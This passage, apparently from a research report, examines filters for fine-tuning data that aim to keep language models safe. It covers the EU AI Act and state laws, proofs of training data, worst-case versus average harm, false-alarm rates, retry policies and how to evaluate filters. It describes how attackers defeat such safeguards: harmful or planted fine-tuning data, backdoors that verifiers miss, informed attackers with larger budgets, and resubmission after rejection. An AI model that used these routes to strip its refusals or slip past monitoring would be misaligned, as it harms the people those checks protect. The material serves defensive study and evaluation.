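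This rule is likely to matter much more to honest developers than the one-third test. A lender that fine-tunes a credit-scoring system on about a thousand past decisions, as in the *SafeTune* case, would be far from becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. But if the fine-tuning made the system favour or penalise applicants because of their sex or religion, it could well count as a substantial modification. The duty to control data quality also comes closer to requiring a filter, in this case one that looks for unfair decisions, than anything in the rules for general-purpose models.

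Exactly what counts as a substantial modification is still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this.

The high-risk rules also don't apply yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a delay of 16 months for the listed sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, explains. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

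### California and New York

Two American state laws on advanced AI barely apply to ordinary fine-tuning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It counts compute from later fine-tuning towards the total, so a very large company that modified another developer's frontier model might be covered. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at large frontier developers. Neither law requires a small company to filter its fine-tuning data, and neither is likely to apply to an individual who removes a downloaded model's refusals.

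### What a developer could prove about private training

A developer who filtered data privately may later want to prove it to others, such as a regulator, a business customer or a provider that will host the finished model. The developer's word is weak evidence, even when backed by a clean dataset, because a dishonest developer could have trained on a different one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a solution to this problem a proof of training data. A developer claims that training on dataset $D$ produced the weights $W$, and a verifier checks the claim. The verifier should accept an honest claim with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and reject a false one with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both well below one half. The researchers have no method that provably achieves this, but they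 offer several practical checks.

The developer hands over the data, the training code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. One check relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For an example $d$, the verifier calculates

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \bar{\ell}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - \ell(d;W),$$

the average loss on examples kept out of training minus the loss on $d$. If the average is 3.2 and the loss on $d$ is 2.9, the score is 0.3. The score should jump at the first saved copy after the model trained on $d$. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the copy or skipped the data.

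A second check fixes the order of the training examples in advance. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the whole dataset, which determines the random order. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a completely different order, so it is very hard to invent a clean dataset afterwards that fits the same weights. The verifier can also repeat suspicious stretches of training and check whether the resulting weights are close to those the developer reported.

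If the verifier samples 1% of the data and repeats none of the training, the new checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The researchers tried them on GPT-2, a small early language model. When they secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one stretch of training data, the memory check didn't detect it, because a verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. But the weights changed more than usual during that stretch, and repeating that part of the training exposed the difference.

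Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud say that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples, and that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious weakness for fine-tuning, where a handful of harmful examples can be enough to make a model unsafe.

The method was designed for long training runs that are too expensive to repeat in full, but the Tulu 3 fine-tuning job in the table used less than a thirty-thousandth of the original model's compute, so a verifier could run it again. The starting point is also public, which makes it harder for a dishonest developer to invent one. However, two runs on the same data end in slightly different weights because of small variations in the hardware, and these differences might hide the effect of a handful of concealed examples among a million.

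Proving that the developer ran a filter takes a further step. If the filter removes everything above a fixed score, the verifier can score the final dataset and look for examples the filter should have removed. A filter that removes the worst fifth, as SafeTulu's did, ranks examples against one another, so the verifier also needs the original dataset. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist before training begins.

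Both kinds of proof require the developer to disclose data and weights, which a hospital or bank might be unable to do. The researchers suggest giving the verifier only fingerprints and running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Trusted hardware could reduce the disclosure further. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of which program ran on which data, so a regulator could confirm, without reading the examples, that a particular filter and training job had run. The regulator would have to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. The record would cover only that job, so the regulator would also need to check that the deployed model has the weights the job produced and that nobody trained it again.

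Even if a developer proved that DataShield had removed the riskiest fifth of an Alpaca sample before Llama 3.1 trained on the rest, a regulator or provider would still have to test the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way answered about a third of plainly harmful requests. The tester would at least know from the proof which data to base the questions on.

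## How the threat model changes the standard for an adequate filter

A filter can be good enough for an honest developer but inadequate for a provider trying to keep harmful help from a malicious customer. The DataShield filter nearly halved the share of plainly harmful requests that Llama 3.1 answered after training on Alpaca. An honest developer would welcome that reduction, but it helps the provider much less, because a malicious customer still gets an answer about one time in three.

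### Average harm and greatest harm

Let $F(D)$ be the data left after a filter $F$ has gone through a dataset $D$, and let $h(F(D))$ be the harm from a model trained on those data. The attack success rate is a simple measure of $h$. Suppose $P$ describes how often honest developers use each dataset. Against accidents, what matters is the expected harm,

$$R_{\text{accident}}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}\big[h(F(D))\big],$$

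an average in which common datasets count for more than rare ones.

Attackers choose their own data, so it makes no difference how common a dataset is. Let $c(D)$ be the cost of obtaining and submitting $D$, and $b$ the attacker's budget. Against attack, what matters is

$$R_{\text{attack}}(F)=\max_{D:\ c(D)\le b,\ F\text{ accepts }D} h(F(D)),$$

the greatest harm from any dataset that the attacker can afford and the filter accepts.

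An outsider who plants examples in other people's data is an intermediate case. This person chooses a set $S$ of at most $m$ examples but doesn't control the rest of the dataset, so the measure combines a maximum with an average:

$$R_{\text{planted}}(F)=\max_{|S|\le m}\ \mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}\big[h(F(D\cup S))\big].$$

Lower values are better in all three formulas, but a filter that rejected every job would score best. These figures therefore mean little without a measure of how much the filter hinders honest users.

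The datasets, filters and percentages in the next table are invented. The percentages are attack success rates after fine-tuning, and the original model's rate is 2%.

| Dataset | Share of honest jobs | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support replies | 50% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| School maths | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyday instructions | 19% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
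| Radio plays | 1% | 80% | 80% | job rejected |
| **Average over honest jobs** | | 16.4% | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| **Greatest harm from an accepted dataset** | | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Filter A nearly halves the average harm because it works on 99% of honest jobs. Its failure on radio plays adds only 0.8 percentage points to the average, but an attacker who knew about this failure would submit radio plays every time. Filter B does almost nothing for honest developers but halves the harm that an attacker can do with these four datasets. A developer should prefer A, while a provider worried mainly about attackers should prefer B.

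Even the 40% for Filter B is too optimistic, since an attacker can also write data that no honest developer would use. The greatest harm found in testing is always a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do, because testing more attacks can only raise it. For honest developers, testing more datasets brings the measured average closer to the true one if the datasets resemble what developers really use. However, outsiders don't know $P$ and have to use stand-ins such as Alpaca and Dolly.

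### Safety and security

Engineers in older industries call these two standards safety and security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to AI. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it and focuses on accidents. Security work protects the system from people who want to exploit it. In aviation, safety covers the upkeep and operation of aircraft, while security includes passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors.

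Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers can estimate their probability from past data and reduce the average risk. Attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for somebody who controls its trigger. Qi, Huang and colleagues therefore describe security as a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise the greatest loss an attacker can cause.

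They also warn against judging a safety measure only by whether attackers can defeat it. Researchers in image recognition had found that a defence attackers could bypass still made models considerably more robust to ordinary distortions. By the same reasoning, an organisation that cares only about determined attackers may neglect cheap measures that would prevent many accidents. A data filter for honest developers could easily be one of them.

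Developers who attend to safety can also overlook security. American medical device makers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. When Qi, Huang and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on Llama 2, they found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which referred to attacks on the model. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety and security as distinct disciplines and argues for managing them within one framework.

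The distinction may matter in court as well. According to Qi, Huang and colleagues, an American company that had no safeguards could be liable for harm from an ordinary failure. If it had followed best practice but users deliberately got around its safeguards, their actions might break the causal link between the company and the harm. But there is no settled best practice for resisting attacks on language models, so it is hard to say what a court would expect of a provider's filter.

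### Testing against somebody who knows the filter

A defender has to commit to a filter before the attacker responds to it. Security researchers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) traces to Kerckhoffs in 1883. If a defence holds under this assumption, its success doesn't depend on the tester not knowing how it works. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the same assumption when testing combinations of safeguards, and identifies the one defence for which the budget didn't allow an informed attack.

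The threat model matters a great deal for data filters. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one at a time is fundamentally limited against attackers.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, show how easily an evaluation can make a defence look stronger than it is. They re-examined two methods that build resistance to harmful fine-tuning into a model's weights before release. The original evaluation of one method didn't vary the random elements of training, and the defence failed in some repeated runs. 75.3% of that evaluation's test examples also appeared in its training data. Although these methods are not data filters, a study of filters could go wrong in the same ways.

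The original study of the other method reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on one approach, and only two were set-ups already known to defeat the defence. If 26 attacks always failed and two always succeeded, the average success rate would be 7%, but an attacker who could choose which attack to use would succeed every time.

The attacker's budget can also change the result. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences for open-weight models with larger attack budgets than such studies usually allow. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout. The paper recommends measuring harm at many points as the budget grows, since the attacker sets the budget after the defender has finished. For a data filter, the corresponding budget would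 include the size of the dataset and the number of submissions.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that people who can change a model's weights have far more options than people who can change only its input, which makes defences against them harder to evaluate. A customer of a hosted service controls only the data and perhaps a few settings, so the provider has a smaller, though still enormous, range of attacks to test than if customers could change the weights directly.

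### Ten attackers among 10,000 jobs

A filter's false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, each from a different customer, and 10 are malicious. Its filter detects 50% of malicious jobs and has a 1% false positive rate, close to the rates that Egler and colleagues report for their auditing agent.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
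| Honest jobs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The provider catches five attackers and blocks about 100 honest jobs. If $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged job is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.001\times 0.5}{0.001\times 0.5+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 4.8\%.$$

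About 95% of the flags are false alarms, even though the filter flags only 1% of honest jobs. People who forget how rare attacks are tend to read a flag as strong evidence of guilt, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that because attacks are rare, false alarms are the main limit on systems that detect intruders in computer networks.

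Measurements on AI systems show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, as in the hypothetical example, only about one in 250 of its alerts would be genuine. The detector also flagged 38.7% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless ones. A provider that measures false positives only on recipes and school maths may therefore badly underestimate the rate for customers who train content moderators or nurses.

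For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the cut-off using only scores on harmless cases, which fixes the false positive rate however rare misuse is. It also points out that coarse scores limit how low that rate can be set. If 3% of honest jobs get the highest possible score, any cut-off that flags anything will flag at least those 3%. This could easily happen when a language model rates jobs from 0 to 10.

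To make at least half of the flags correct in the hypothetical example, the provider would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.05%, or one honest job in 2,000. If a filter flags none of $n$ independent honest jobs, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly $3/n$, so the provider would need about 6,000 honest jobs without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

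Whether a filter is adequate depends largely on what happens to the jobs it flags. Rejecting 100 honest jobs to stop five attackers is hard to justify unless the attackers could do very serious harm. Having an employee review all 105 flagged jobs is much more reasonable, although the employee may misjudge some of them.

### Retries, account checks and cost

The five attackers who were caught can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of getting at least one job through in $k$ attempts is $1-0.5^k$. With three attempts, that is 87.5%, so almost nine of the ten attackers would succeed.

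Account checks reduce this figure, but some also hurt honest customers. The table compares four policies, assuming an attacker makes at most three attempts and an honest customer resubmits a flagged job once.

| Policy | Attackers who succeed, out of 10 | Honest customers suspended, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| No suspensions | 8.75 | 0 |
| Suspend after one flag, with half of the attackers' attempts to open a new account succeeding | 6.6 | about 100 |
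| Suspend after one flag, with no new accounts | 5 | about 100 |
| Suspend after two flags, with no new accounts | 7.5 | about 1 |

Limiting retries cannot bring the first column below five, because half of the attackers pass on their first attempt. That requires a better filter or checks on how people use the finished model.

Waiting for a second flag probably protects honest customers less than the figure of one suspended customer suggests, because that figure assumes that the filter's errors are independent, and they usually aren't. The academic whose political data OpenAI rejected would probably be rejected again with the same data the next day. For customers like that, the figure could be much closer to 100 than to one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this general kind for computer networks, where acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources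 and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

The attackers' attempts aren't independent either. If the filter always gives the same dataset the same score, resubmitting a rejected dataset achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each rejection may have a better than 50% chance of success on the next attempt.

Account history can also mislead. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. Their safety test, which includes requests to promote political beliefs, almost certainly triggered the flag. They couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped the ten questions involved.

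Unlike a limit, a cost discourages attempts without forbidding them. With a detection rate $d$, an attacker who keeps trying needs $1/(1-d)$ attempts on average, which is two at 50% and ten at 90%. The 2023 attack cost $0.20, so ten attempts at that price would cost $2. The provider could charge $50 to verify each new account, but 10,000 customers would then pay $500,000 in total so that ten attackers each faced a $50 fee. A refundable deposit would be fairer to honest customers, as long as the provider returned it after a false alarm.

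### Is an imperfect filter still worth having?

Defenders of imperfect filters reply that few malicious customers are experts with unlimited patience. Qi, Huang and colleagues describe a grey area between accident and attack, in which casual users try to provoke bad behaviour out of curiosity or for fun. Such a user might give up after a filter rejects a file of openly harmful examples.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to test this reply. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the results to estimate how much effort that takes. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how much misuse the extra effort would prevent. Under this approach, a safeguard that experts can eventually defeat still has some value, but the developer has to state how much misuse it prevents and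 defend that estimate.

Suppose that six of the ten malicious customers are casual and four are determined. Casual customers try once, and the filter catches 90% of them. Determined customers try three times, and the filter has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt. On average, 0.6 casual and 3.5 determined customers succeed, so the filter stops almost six of the ten. That is a good result if all ten would do about the same amount of harm. But if each determined customer would do 100 times as much harm as a casual one, the filter prevents only 14% of the total harm.

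Deterrence is therefore a much better reason to filter for common, minor misuse than for rare catastrophes. It also depends on what other models are available. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that if open-weight models become as capable as closed ones and can't be safeguarded, protecting closed models won't reduce the overall risk of misuse. That seems too strong for casual customers, many of whom wouldn't know how to fine-tune a model on their own machine. But a determined attacker would choose whichever option was less trouble, so a provider's filter can't impose more trouble than switching to a suitable open-weight model would.

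Making attacks harder on average also doesn't by itself meet the worst-case standard, as Qi, Wei and colleagues note. A provider that relies on deterrence should call its filter a deterrent and not claim that it prevents attacks.

### Showing that a filter helped

An honest developer needs only an improvement in the average, but Fraser and colleagues found that this can be surprisingly hard to demonstrate. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times with a different random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests and measured the share each one fulfilled.

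In the most extreme case, the same Llama model trained on the same Dolly data with the same settings fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another. A single model's score also changed when the researchers repeated the test, because models usually choose their words partly at random. One fine-tuned model refused a racist request in one run and complied in another.

A developer who trained once without a filter and once with it could therefore see a nine-point drop that the filter did not cause. A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four. If so, comparing five filtered runs with five unfiltered ones gives a margin of error of nearly six points. To measure the filter's effect to within two points, the developer would need about 30 runs of each kind. At the $37.95 that Fraser and colleagues paid to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on Dolly,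 ten runs would cost about $380 and sixty runs about $2,300.

Most of their results varied less than this, so fewer runs are often enough. SafeTulu's gains of 4.7 to 10.7 points, each from three runs per dataset, are about as large as the spread in the extreme case, but all four models improved, which is reassuring.

Customers of hosted services may also mistake the effect of the provider's safeguards for the effect of their own filter. GPT-4o mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly than before, which Fraser and colleagues attribute to safeguards that OpenAI had added to its service. A customer who had filtered the data first might easily have concluded that the filter caused the drop.

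The choice of test can even reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on school maths was clearly less harmful than the original on one set of harmful requests and more harmful on another. In the same study, a Qwen model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A filter that only kept such a model coherent would appear to have protected its refusals.

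If a developer filters out a fifth of the data and still makes one pass over the rest, training also takes a fifth fewer steps, which may itself affect safety. For a fair comparison, the developer can train a second model with a random fifth of the data removed, so that the two runs differ only in which examples they leave out.

### What a filter paper should report

The two threat models call for different evidence.

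| | Accidents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Datasets like those honest developers use, with a reason for thinking so | Datasets from testers who know the filter and try to defeat it |
| Main result | Average harm with the filter, without it and after random removal | Greatest harm from any accepted dataset, at several budgets |
| Repeated runs | The average and the spread | The worst run and the number of runs |
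| Cost to honest users | Accuracy on the task and refusals of harmless requests | The false positive rate for whole jobs, with the number and kinds of honest jobs tested |
| Conditions | Models, training settings, safety tests and judges | The testers' knowledge, time, money and number of submissions |

A paper on accidents should also report the harm rate of the model before fine-tuning. A paper on attacks should state how rare the researchers expect attacks to be and calculate how many of the filter's flags would be correct at that rate. If the filter is meant for both, the paper needs both kinds of evidence, since a good average result shows little about the greatest harm an attacker could cause.

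A claim about a filter can be useful even if the filter doesn't stop every attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a filter might be that five testers who knew how it worked, each with 20 submissions and $1,000, never obtained a model that answered more than 10% of a stated set of harmful requests. The claim might also state that the filter wrongly flagged 3 of 6,000 honest jobs. A provider could then compare the testers' knowledge and resources with those of the attackers it expects. If a filter has been tested only on Alpaca and Dolly, researchers could claim that it reduces accidental damage on those two public datasets, without making any claim about attackers.
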